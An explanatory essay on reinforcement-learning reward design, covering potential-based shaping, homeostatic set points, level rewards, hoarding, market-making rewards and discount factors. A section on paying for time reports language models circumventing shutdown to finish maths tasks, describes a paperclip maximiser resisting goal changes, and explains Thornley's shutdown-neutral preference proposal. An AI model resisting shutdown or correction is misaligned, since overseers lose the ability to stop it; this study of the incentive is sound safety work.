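In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on a much harder problem. They trained a simulated version of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot, to run and turn at commanded speeds. To the task rewards they added three hints, which rewarded the robot for keeping its torso upright, its body at a height of about 0.6 metres, and its legs straight and symmetrical. The direct version rewarded the robot at every time step according to its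 current posture, as a level reward does. The potential-based version rewarded it for improving its posture and penalised it when its posture got worse. A third group of robots trained without hints.

Ten robots trained in each of three groups. All three reached similar performance, and the potential-based group learned only slightly faster. Robots without hints tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed during turns, and both kinds of hint fixed these problems.

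When the researchers varied the weight of each shaping reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, the potential-based rewards worked across a much wider range than the direct ones. With large direct rewards, the robots kept good posture but ran less well. The reward for staying upright did the most harm, because a running body leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct rewards held the robot at an average height of 0.596 metres, close to the target, while the potential-based rewards let it run at 0.639 metres.

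That is roughly what the theorem predicts, but the researchers had given up its strict guarantee. They found that discounting inside the bonus made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 there and kept a discount factor of 0.99 for the return. As in the slot, this adds a level reward of 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, times the potential. The tuned direct reward for staying upright had a weight of 5, which is 500 times larger, and this may be why Jeon and colleagues saw so little distortion. Their results come from a single simulated robot, but they give designers a practical reason to prefer potential-based hints, because finding weights that work takes less trial and error.

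### Holding a stock at a set point

In the slot, a larger stock is always better. Bodies work differently, since both too little and too much glucose are dangerous. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, built a theory of animal motivation on this fact. Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or glucose, has an ideal level called a set point. The drive D measures how far the body is from its set points, and the reward for an action is the reduction in drive:

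r(t) = D(t) − D(t+1)

The same food can be a reward or a punishment depending on the state of the body. For example, if the drive is the distance between a quantity's current level and its set point of 10, a meal that raises the level from 6 to 9 reduces the drive from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. A second identical meal raises the level to 12 and the drive to 2, which gives a reward of −1.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal maximising this reward also minimises its total discounted deviation from the set point. For a path of w steps, the discounted rewards add up to

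(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Each deviation after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, so the path with the most reward is the path with the least discounted deviation. Their proof considers only paths that end at the set point, which removes a leftover term for the final deviation. Real animals keep getting hungry, so they don't stay at the set point, but the leftover term also vanishes in a task without an end if the deviations are bounded. This is again the identity for discounted net change, with the negative of the drive as the stock.

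If γ is 1, the factor 1 − γ is zero and the result no longer holds. The rewards add up to the first deviation minus the last, so the animal has no reason to care what happens in between. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's walk from a drop-off point on a hill to a pickup point, where height stands for drive. If every metre of descent earns a point and every metre of climbing loses one, all routes earn the same total. With discounting, the best plan is to go down at once, stay at the bottom as long as possible and climb only at the end.

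Three paths that start with a deviation of 4 and end at the set point show the effect at γ = 0.9:

| Deviation over time | Reward without discounting | Discounted reward | Discounted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 4, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 3.20 | 8.00 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 0 | 4 | 2.92 | 10.84 |

*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) notes that later work has connected homeostatic reward with potential-based shaping. As before, the difference is that shaping multiplies the later term by γ. If homeostatic reward were D(t) − γD(t+1), every path in an endless task would earn the same discounted total, D₀, and the reward would give the animal no reason to eat.

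Animals sometimes move away from a set point on purpose. Alcohol lowers a rat's body temperature, but when a signal preceded each injection, the drop faded over eight days. On the ninth day, the signal came without alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response, because a small deviation now prevents a larger one later. This shows that their theory can accommodate behaviour that seems to contradict it, though they already knew the rat results when they built the simulation.

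Their account of overeating shows what happens when a gross-flow reward is added to a reward for net change. Suppose each portion of very tasty food gives the animal a bonus T on top of the reward for reducing its drive, and the bonus is never subtracted later. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point and each portion raises the level by K, the animal behaves exactly as if its set point were higher by T/(2K). For example, a bonus of 4 and portions of 2 raise the effective set point by 1. In a simulation, agents that started 50 units below the set point settled at it when they ate normal food and above it when they ate the tasty kind.

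### Language models with a target to hold

Unlike an open-ended stock, a set point gives an agent a reason to stop. At the target, the best action is to do nothing until something disturbs the level. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can keep a level at its target when a prompt explains the rule. They used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, and ran each test ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current level, its latest rewards and the full history, and replied with the number of units to consume. The level also drifted at random.

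The model earned 1 point per unit consumed. At each step when the level was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points per unit of deviation. The consumption reward gives little incentive to overeat because it telescopes: total consumption equals the rise in the level plus whatever random drift removed. Finishing at the top of the permitted band instead of at the target therefore gains only 10 points over the whole run, while going one unit past the band loses 110 points per step.

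Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage, but with two independent quantities, both in some runs pushed one of them far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels under control for about 40 steps, then kept adding to one that was already too high and ended with it 227 units above the target. In another, it kept raising the amount it consumed by five, with a few interruptions, until it was consuming 325 units at a time. By then the level was almost 11,000 units too high, and the model was losing about 110,000 points per step to gain 325.

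The rewards can't explain this behaviour, since the models gave up far more than they gained. Nobody trained the models on these rewards, so the runs are weak evidence of what such training would produce. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including that the models were imitating their own earlier replies. That would fit the evenly spaced portions, but they haven't tested it. They also give no overall failure rates, and far stronger models have since replaced the two they used.

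A related test used two open-ended totals. The model could distribute up to 10 units per step between them, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided the units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it put all 10 into the same total, and it finished with 1,076 in one and 154 in the other. Adding a hint about balance to the prompt helped but didn't eliminate the problem. The models coped with one set point but struggled with two set points or two open-ended totals, so their difficulty probably had more to do with managing two quantities over many turns than with knowing when to stop.

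## Rewarding the standing stock

In the slot example, "build once and keep" earns a level reward of 1 on every step, so at γ = 0.9 it returns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, up from 1 under the gross-flow reward. The loop of building and dismantling still returns 5.26, because the slot is full after exactly those steps on which the agent builds.

### What a longer life is worth

Most things wear out eventually. Suppose that a unit survives each step with probability q. The agent earns 1 for it when it makes it. One step later the unit is still there with probability q, and discounting multiplies that reward by γ, so it adds γq on average. The step after adds (γq)², and so on. The expected return from making one unit is therefore

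1 + γq + (γq)² + … = 1/(1 − γq)

| Chance of surviving a step | Average life in steps | Gross-flow reward | Level reward, γ = 0.99 | Level reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9.2 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 50.3 | 9.2 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 100 | 10 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent with a level reward gets a higher expected return from making one unit with a 99% chance of surviving each step than from making five units that each have a 90% chance. Making six of the less durable units would give a higher expected return than making the one durable unit.

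The formula contains γ and q only as a product, so discounting has the same effect as faster decay. At γ = 0.9, raising the chance of survival q from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the unit last ten times as long but less than doubles the discounted reward the agent gets from it. A level reward strongly encourages durability only in an agent that weights the future heavily.

The same trade-off decides which of two factories is better. The first makes 10 units per step and loses 10% of its stock per step. The second makes 6 and loses 5%. A stock stops growing when losses equal production, so if p is production and d is the fraction lost per step, it settles where p = dS, or

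S = p/d

The first factory's stock settles at 10/0.1 = 100 units and the second's at 6/0.05 = 120. Rewarding output favors the first factory, while rewarding the long-run stock favors the second.

But if both factories start empty, the first has the larger stock until step 32, and an agent that discounts heavily will care more about those early steps. Comparing p/(1 − γq) for the two factories shows that the second earns more only if γ is above about 0.976. So a designer who rewards the stock, as they should, could still get the first factory if γ is too low.

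### Sellers and renters

Economists have argued for decades about a similar choice. A firm that sells a washing machine gets paid once, like an agent with a gross-flow reward, while a firm that rents the machine out gets paid for as long as it works. The worry is that the seller will practice planned obsolescence, making machines that break so that customers have to buy new ones.

*Antitrust Perspectives for Durable-Goods Markets* (Waldman, 2004) reviews the debate. In the early 1970s the economist Peter Swan argued that even a monopolist has no reason to shorten a washing machine's life. He reasoned that customers want clean clothes and will pay less for a machine that provides fewer years of them. Whatever amount of washing the firm decides to supply, it makes the most money by supplying it as cheaply as possible.

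In light of Swan's argument, a gross-flow reward is odd because it gives an agent the same credit for each item it produces, whether or not the item lasts, like a customer who pays the same price for every machine and never learns which ones break.

Bulow (1986), in *An Economic Theory of Planned Obsolescence*, found a gap in Swan's reasoning that applies even when customers know exactly what they are buying. After a monopolist has sold its machines, it no longer loses anything when their value falls, so it makes more and lets the price drop. Customers expect this and pay less from the start. If the machines wear out sooner, fewer old ones remain to push down the later price, and the monopolist recovers some of its profit. A firm that rents out its machines doesn't have this problem, because it still owns the old ones and would bear the loss.

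In Bulow's two-period example, a unit costs 20 to make in the first period, whether or not it lasts into the second, and 10 to make in the second. In each period, a unit's rental value is 100 minus the number of units in use.

| | Rents out its units | Sells its units |
|---|---|---|
| Units made in period 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Share that survive to period 2 | all | half |
| New units in period 2 | 0 | 35 |
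| Profit | 4,050 | 3,725 |
| Customers' gain | 2,025 | 2,312.5 |
| Total | 6,075 | 6,037.5 |

The seller lets half of its units fall apart even though making them all last would have cost nothing. If it had done so, it could have earned at most 3,645. Customers do better when the firm sells, because they get more units at lower prices, but the waste is large enough that the total is smaller.

Bulow's result has exceptions. A firm with competitors may want its products to last, because the old units leave less room in the market for rivals. That gives it a reason to sell instead of rent as competition grows. Consistent with this, the share of revenue from sales rose between 1970 and 1983 from 27% to 58% at IBM and from 22% to 46% at Xerox. Bulow gives several reasons to treat this as weak evidence, including changes in tax law.

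Waldman doubts that the problem is common in the form Bulow described, since a firm can often promise in a contract not to cut its price, or build a reputation for not doing so. But Waldman also rejects Swan's assumption that several worn-out units can do the job of one new one. Three old toasters, for example, can't be combined into a new one. Without that assumption, even Swan's monopolist may choose the wrong durability.

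A seller gains from short-lived products only if it has market power and some trouble making promises. An agent with a gross-flow reward and limited storage gains from short-lived units without either condition, because the reward for a new unit never falls.

### Codebases as stocks

A company's code is also a stock. Programmers add to it, and other programmers have to work with it for years. A coding agent rewarded for finishing a task is like a seller paid at the time of sale, because its reward doesn't depend on how its code affects later work.

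*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), for instance, uses a reward equal to the share of target checks that the agent's code passes, which drops to zero if the code breaks any of the tests for existing behaviour. The penalty protects what the program already does, but the reward gives the agent no reason to write code that the next person can extend, since a tangled solution and a clean one that pass the same checks earn the same reward.

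*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) tries to fix this by having a grader inspect passing solutions and shift credit towards the better ones. Compared with a pass-or-fail reward, this improved pass rates later in one benchmark and reduced the number of turns the agent took. It is a partial step towards rewarding durability, because the grader judges how maintainable the code looks rather than how well it holds up over time.

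In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether today's agents write maintainable code. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had an agent write them again, keeping only versions that passed the existing tests. Then they asked an agent to solve a further task, building on either the agent's version or the original human one. They did this with four models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, on four benchmarks.

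In 12 of the 16 combinations, the second agent solved fewer tasks when it built on agent code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. On average the drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors explained more of it.

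This is decent evidence that code that passes its tests can still have hidden problems, but each combination ran only once per task, and one benchmark contributed only 16 tasks to the comparison. The follow-up tasks and their tests also came from the original projects, so they may suit the human code slightly better.

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own code over 36 problems with 3 to 8 stages each. They measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Erosion rose in 77% of runs. The code passed the core tests in 65% of first stages and 36% of last stages, though later stages may also be harder. When prompts asked for clean code, the code started out better but got worse at the same rate.

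Another approach is to check how long agents' code stays in place. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed code from 2,802 accepted changes to 215 open-source projects and found that people and agents did not modify agent code sooner than human code in the same project. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, then analysed the same code in 88 ways. Code from agents that work under close human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code. For Devin, which works alone, the result depended on whether the analysis treated every line as independent. Across projects, 15 of 22 analyses showed its code changing sooner than human code under that assumption, but only 3 did after allowing for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together.

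Neither kind of study varies the reward used in training. They compare agents with people, or early code with later code, so they can't show that rewarding agents for each finished task causes the problems.

Rewarding survival directly could also encourage obscure code. A line may last because it is good, or because nobody understands it well enough to remove it, and an agent rewarded for every line still in place would gain from writing lines that nobody understands. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks a more useful stock by checking which problems introduced by AI-written changes remain in the latest version.

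### Hoarding

Code that nobody can remove is one case of a general problem with level rewards. The agent loses reward whenever the stock falls, even if it falls because somebody is using it as intended.

Suppose an agent manages a store of medicine and earns 1 per step for each box on the shelf. If γ = 0.99 and each box has a 99% chance of surviving each step, a box on the shelf is worth about 50 to the agent, so it will hand one over only for a reward of at least that much. If the designer adds a reward of 10 for each patient treated, the agent will still keep its stock and treat no one.

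An agent resists giving up stock more strongly when it can't replace what it gives away. In the slot example, an agent that loses its unit can build another on the next step, so it loses only 1 in reward. If it could never build again, it would lose the full 10. The medicine store is closer to the second case if the agent is already ordering as much as it can, because it can't order extra to replace a box that leaves.

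The agent's incentives also depend on where the meter counts boxes. If it counts only boxes in the store, the agent gains from keeping them there, and what happens to them outside doesn't affect its reward. If it counts boxes anywhere, the agent can deliver them, but it gains from stopping patients from opening them. The paperclip maximiser has the same incentive when its goal counts how long each clip lasts, so it would guard every clip in existence. According to LessWrong, it would also refuse to change its goal, since a machine with a different goal would leave fewer paperclips. A machine whose goal was only to manufacture clips would still have that reason to keep its goal, but it wouldn't have the incentive to guard existing clips.

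Capping the reward, as with the set points in the previous section, gives the agent a reason to stop accumulating, but it doesn't help with withdrawals when the stock is at or below the cap.

### A deposit in Pokémon Red

Peter Whidden, a software engineer, ran into a version of this problem while training an agent to play Pokémon Red, and described it in the video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Part of the agent's reward depended on the combined levels of the creatures in its party. The game's Pokémon Centers have a computer for storing creatures.

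HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* reports that the agent once pressed enough buttons at the computer in the Pokémon Center to deposit a creature. The total dropped sharply, and the agent received a large negative reward. Whidden said this single loss was enough to make the agent avoid the whole building from then on.

The penalty for a drop in the total suggests that the agent was rewarded for changes in the total, which creates much the same incentives as rewarding the total itself. The total counted levels in the party but not in the storage box, so moving the creature to storage registered as a loss, even though it was safe there and the agent could have taken it out again to recover the levels.

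The incentive gave the agent a reason not to deposit creatures, but no reason to stop going to the Center, where it could have healed its party without using the computer. Avoiding the Center was a failure of learning, and a serious one, given how much less progress Pleines and colleagues' agents made when they didn't use the Centers.

If the penalty were removed but every increase were still rewarded, the agent could collect reward repeatedly by depositing and withdrawing the same creature. Counting stored creatures in the total would avoid both problems, as would rewarding the agent only when the total exceeds its previous record. Under the second rule, depositing a creature would not reduce the agent's reward, and withdrawing it would not add any.

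### Inventory in market making

A market maker is a trader who offers to buy and sell the same share at all times. Suppose it offers to buy at 99.50 and sell at 101.00. If 100 shares trade on each side, it makes 150 and has no shares left over. If only one side trades, it is left with an inventory, which exposes it to gains or losses as the price moves.

Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to do this on reconstructed order data for ten European shares. The obvious reward is profit, which they calculated at each step as

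profit from trades, relative to the current price + inventory × change in price

The current price here is the mid-price, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The second term revalues everything the agent already holds. An agent with 1,000 shares gets a reward of 20 when the price rises by 0.02, even if it doesn't trade. The agent can therefore gain by building up a large position to bet on where the price is going. The paper's basic agents did this, and their results varied greatly from day to day.

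Spooner and colleagues tried two ways of dampening the second term. The symmetric version shrinks both gains and losses on the inventory, while the asymmetric version shrinks only the gains. With a dampening factor of 0.6, the 1,000 shares earn 8 under either version when the price rises by 0.02. When it falls by 0.02, they lose 8 under the symmetric version and 20 under the asymmetric one. If the price is equally likely to rise or fall, holding the shares earns nothing on average under the symmetric version but loses 6 under the asymmetric one, so only the asymmetric version gives the agent a reason to keep its inventory small when it can't predict the price.

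For HSBC shares, the average daily profit, in units of 10,000 market spreads (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), was −12 with the plain reward (standard deviation 155), −12 with symmetric dampening (214) and 14 with asymmetric dampening (11). Asymmetric dampening reduced the variation for all ten shares, but it raised the average profit for only five and lowered it for some of the others.

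Later papers mostly agree that profit alone is a bad reward for market making. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that agents trained only on profit can be ineffective and unstable. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) combined asymmetric dampening with a reward for good trading prices and a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory.

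*Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that revaluing the inventory at each step causes the speculation. It describes the revaluation as potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. If the agent earned only cash as it traded, and its remaining shares were valued at the end of the day, it would gain just as much from holding shares that went up, but it would receive that reward later. The paper also includes an extra penalty for holding inventory, which does change the agent's incentives.

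Whether speculation is a fault depends on what the designer wants. In *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019) found that their agent learned to hold shares when prices were drifting up and to short them when prices were drifting down. This is a sensible way to make money, and the reward measured profit correctly. But a bank that also cares about the risk of a large loss has to include that risk in the reward.

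### Paying for time

A level reward can also give an agent an incentive to stay on, even if nobody specified one, because a positive reward at every step adds up to more over more steps. If an agent keeps a stock of 100 units at γ = 0.99, switching it off for good would reduce its discounted return by 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000.

A negative reward at every step has the opposite effect. Designers often subtract 1 per step to make an agent hurry. Suppose the task takes another 50 steps and earns 10 at the end, without discounting. Finishing it gives a return of −40. If the agent can end the episode on the next step by driving off a cliff, and the designer forgot to penalise that, driving off the cliff gives a higher return of −1.

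In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. If the agent can affect when the episode ends, the same change can cause an agent that would have finished quickly to avoid finishing at all.

Rewarding changes and rewarding holdings also create different incentives here. An agent with a full slot has nothing more to gain from a net-change reward, so it loses nothing if the episode stops, as long as stopping doesn't count as losing the unit. With a level reward, the same agent loses 10 if the episode stops.

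*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the three models they tested. Nobody had given these models a level reward, and they may just have been trying to finish their task, so the study provides little evidence about the incentive described here.

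### Preferences between lives of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed removing the incentive by changing what the agent compares. His proposal starts from a theorem about an agent that can press its own off switch, prevent someone else from pressing it, or leave it alone. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares about tampering with the switch only for its effects. Such an agent will prevent the pressing if it prefers what will happen when the switch stays unpressed, and will press the switch if it prefers what will happen when somebody presses it.

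That leaves very little room for an agent that behaves well. An agent that scores every future by a single number, as agents with ordinary rewards do, leaves the switch alone only when the two futures have exactly the same score. A difference of one paperclip is enough to make it interfere.

Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens to the agent until it shuts down. Such an agent prefers ten paperclips to five if both trajectories last 100 steps. It has no preference between a 100-step trajectory and a 200-step one, and improving either of them doesn't create a preference. People can have similar preferences. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none when the mint comes with chocolate chips, even though they like mint with chips better than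 plain mint.

In practice the agent won't know how long it will last, so it has to choose between gambles. Thornley argues that a competent agent with these preferences won't pay anything to shift the odds from one length to another. One of Thornley's examples shows how this works. Resisting shutdown costs the agent one paperclip but makes a long life much more likely:

| | Chance of a short life | Clips if short | Chance of a long life | Clips if long | Expected clips |
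|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each possible length of its life. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 clip instead of 0 if its life is short, and 3 instead of 2 if its life is long. It therefore allows shutdown, which is better in both cases.

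The argument depends on resistance to shutdown using some of the agent's resources, which it nearly always will. Thornley accepts that there are exceptions. For example, an agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch because that was the most convenient spot. The remedy is to have several switches in different places.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small simulated agents, as Thorstad describes. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the game last longer. Training gave them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Cullen and colleagues then scored the agents on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality was highest when an agent was equally likely to choose each possible length. Usefulness was the coins an agent collected as a fraction of the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The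 agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can get a perfect usefulness score while collecting far fewer coins than it could. Suppose the short game has one coin and the long game has a thousand. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects a thousand. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages about 500, but still gets a perfect usefulness score. The gap can be as large as you like. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and who forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

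I think the objection holds for the grid, but the problem is smaller elsewhere. An agent in the real world can rarely be sure how long it will last, so it won't usually be choosing at random between a short life and a long one. The remaining drawback is that it won't use resources purely to keep itself running. A delivery robot, for example, might skip a repair that would have prevented a breakdown next month. Its owners would have to schedule the repair themselves or make repairs part of its job.

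Thorstad also questions whether the theorem describes the agents we should worry about. When a person asks an agent to shut down, the agent learns that something may be badly wrong, and an agent that cares about what people want may then prefer to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on the street but drops it when told to. This is a fair point about agents with some concern for people, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has learned to care only about the size of a stock. A request to shut down gives that agent no reason to want a smaller stock.

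## Discounting later rewards

A designer has to decide both what to reward and how much later rewards should count. The second choice can matter as much as the first. In the two-factory example, which factory a level reward favoured depended on the discount factor γ.

Exponential discounting multiplies a reward that is k steps away by γᵏ. The weights of all future steps add up to

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

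This sum is called the effective horizon. A discounted agent that earns 1 per step forever has the same return as an undiscounted agent that earns 1 per step for that many steps and then stops. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, though. When γ is close to 1, a reward exactly one horizon away counts for about 37% of its full value.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight 10 steps away | Weight 100 steps away | Weight 1,000 steps away |
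|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

### Two reasons to discount

Sometimes γ describes what the designer wants. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of money, which is worth more now than later. Here (1 − γ)/γ is an interest rate, so a γ of 0.95 corresponds to about 5.3% per step. Another example is a robot that somebody might switch off. If the chance of this is 1 − γ at every step, and the robot's actions don't affect it, the discounted sum equals the total reward the robot can expect before it stops.

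More often, γ serves to make learning easier. Many algorithms repeatedly revise their estimate of each state's value using their estimates for the states that follow. With exact updates, each round shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. Cutting the error to a tenth takes at most 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the basic procedure might not converge. A lower γ also makes the estimates less noisy, because distant rewards affect them less, but it biases them towards the near future.

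Discounting gives the agent the same incentives whatever the designer's reason for using it. A designer who lowers γ to stabilise training also makes the agent give less weight to later rewards, perhaps without meaning to. Dewanto and Gallagher note that in a finite task the best policy changes at only a finite number of values of γ, and stays the same above the highest of them. A designer could safely use any γ above that point, but usually doesn't know where it is.

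### Harvesting a stock

The danger of a low γ is easiest to see when an agent earns reward by using up something that grows. Suppose the fish in a lake multiply by 1 + g at each step, and the agent gets 1 for every fish it takes. A fish that it leaves in the lake for one step becomes 1 + g fish, which are worth γ(1 + g) now. The agent therefore waits only if

γ(1 + g) > 1

If the fish in a lake grow in number by 5% per step, waiting to catch them earns more than catching them now only when the discount factor γ is above 1/1.05, or about 0.952. If the lake holds 100 fish and γ is 0.9, taking them all now earns 100, while waiting one step and then taking them earns 0.9 × 105 = 94.5. The agent therefore empties the lake at once and never catches another fish. At γ = 0.99, waiting one step earns about 104.

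The agent waits only if the fish grow faster than (1 − γ)/γ, which is 11.1% at γ = 0.9 and 1.0% at γ = 0.99. An owner who could sell the fish and earn that rate of interest on the money in a bank would make the same decision.

Above the threshold, with a constant growth rate, waiting one more step is always better, so an agent that follows this reasoning never takes a fish and never earns anything. Real populations grow more slowly as they fill the available space. Suppose the lake has room for 1,000 fish, and the X fish left after a harvest increase by 0.2X(1 − X/1000) before the next one. Leaving one more fish then adds 0.2(1 − 2X/1000) to the growth. The agent does best when it leaves enough fish that this extra growth equals the interest rate.

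| γ | Fish left after each harvest | Later catch per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 475 | 49.9 |
| 0.95 | 368 | 46.5 |
| 0.9 | 222 | 34.6 |
| 0.83 or lower | 0 | 0 |

The largest catch the lake can sustain is 50 fish per step, which leaves 500 fish after each catch. At γ = 0.99 the agent comes very close to this. At γ = 0.9 it takes more at the start, but then keeps fewer than half as many fish in the lake and sustains a catch about 30% smaller.

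In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark similarly showed that an owner who wants the largest possible profit may do best by hunting a species to extinction. This can happen if the discount rate is far enough above the population's maximum growth rate and the last animals still sell for more than they cost to catch. The lake meets the second condition because the agent fishes for free. If fish became harder to catch as they became rarer, the agent might leave some even at a low γ.

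The same γ would do no such damage under a level reward, which would give the agent no reason to take any fish.

### Choosing a creature in Pokémon Red

A low γ can also make an agent rush an early decision. In one experiment, Pleines and colleagues let their Pokémon Red agent choose its first creature. It consistently chose Charmander, even though Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. The agent earns rewards as soon as it picks a creature, so it picked the one it could reach soonest. Squirtle takes one more action to reach than Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more.

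The researchers used a γ of 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. Beating Brock takes over 3,000 steps on average, and 0.997³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.0001, so the reward of 2 for beating him is worth about 0.00024 at the moment of choice. A one-step delay in the reward of 2 for picking a creature lowers that reward's value by 0.006, about 25 times the discounted value of beating Brock. Even if Squirtle were certain to beat Brock and Charmander were certain to lose, these two rewards alone would favour Charmander.

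Charmander was slower in the long run. When the researchers assigned each agent's first creature and removed the healing reward, agents took an average of 11,694 steps to beat Brock with Charmander and 5,497 with Squirtle.

Pleines and colleagues give a second possible cause. The agent learned from stretches of 2,048 steps, so the choice of creature and the fight with Brock usually fell in different stretches. The agent's estimates of future reward could in principle have connected the two, but learning this way is slow and noisy. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of short stretches from that of discounting.

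Raising γ to 0.999 would make the reward for beating Brock worth about 0.1 at the moment of choice, and a step's delay would reduce the return by only 0.002. Picking Squirtle would then be worthwhile if it raised the chance of winning by just 2 percentage points. The researchers tried 0.999 and 0.9995 when they tuned the training, but they settled on 0.997, which worked best for learning but was too low to make picking Squirtle worthwhile. They suggest training agents on larger actions, such as "choose a creature", so that all three options take one step.

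### Using a discount to shorten agents' work

Most developers of language models avoid this bias by not discounting. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. A response has a limited length, so its total reward is finite even without discounting. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that discounting would weaken the reward for a correct answer, because that reward usually comes at the end. At a γ of 0.99 per token, the reward for a correct answer that took 1,000 tokens would shrink to about 0.00004 of its full value.

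But a bias towards finishing early can be useful, because every search or tool call costs time and money. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a research agent whose training discounts the reward for correct runs. If a correct run has T steps and earns r, step i receives

r × γ^(T − i)

If two runs are both correct, the early steps of the shorter one therefore earn more reward. Moonshot AI doesn't compare this with training without a discount, so we can't tell how much the discount shortened the runs.

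*IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used the same formula for another research agent and did compare results with and without the discount. The discount shortened the average run by 5.7%, from 19.13 turns to 18.04. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 49.1% with the discount and 48.3% without it. The agent averaged 16.45 turns before reinforcement learning, so the discount prevented about 40% of the increase that training otherwise caused.

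A number-guessing game gives a cleaner test because the best strategy is known. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. The quickest method is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and needs about 5.6 guesses. With lower γ, the model learned to use fewer turns, approaching 5.6. Liu and colleagues also point out that some common training methods treat a whole run as a single action, which rules out discounting between turns.

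*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, applies a discount to the reasoning that models write before answering maths problems. They proved that if the model chooses from a finite set of policies and γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible chance of success and, among policies with that chance, the shortest successful runs. At a lower γ, the best policy may fail more often but finish sooner.

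Their experiments fit this. On a set of school maths problems, discounting shortened one model's answers by 22% and another's by 13%, with almost no change in accuracy. This is partly due to how they chose γ, because they reported the value that gave the shortest answers while matching the undiscounted model's accuracy in training. Still, the result shows that such a value existed. When they discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, partly because the model sometimes left zeros off long numbers.

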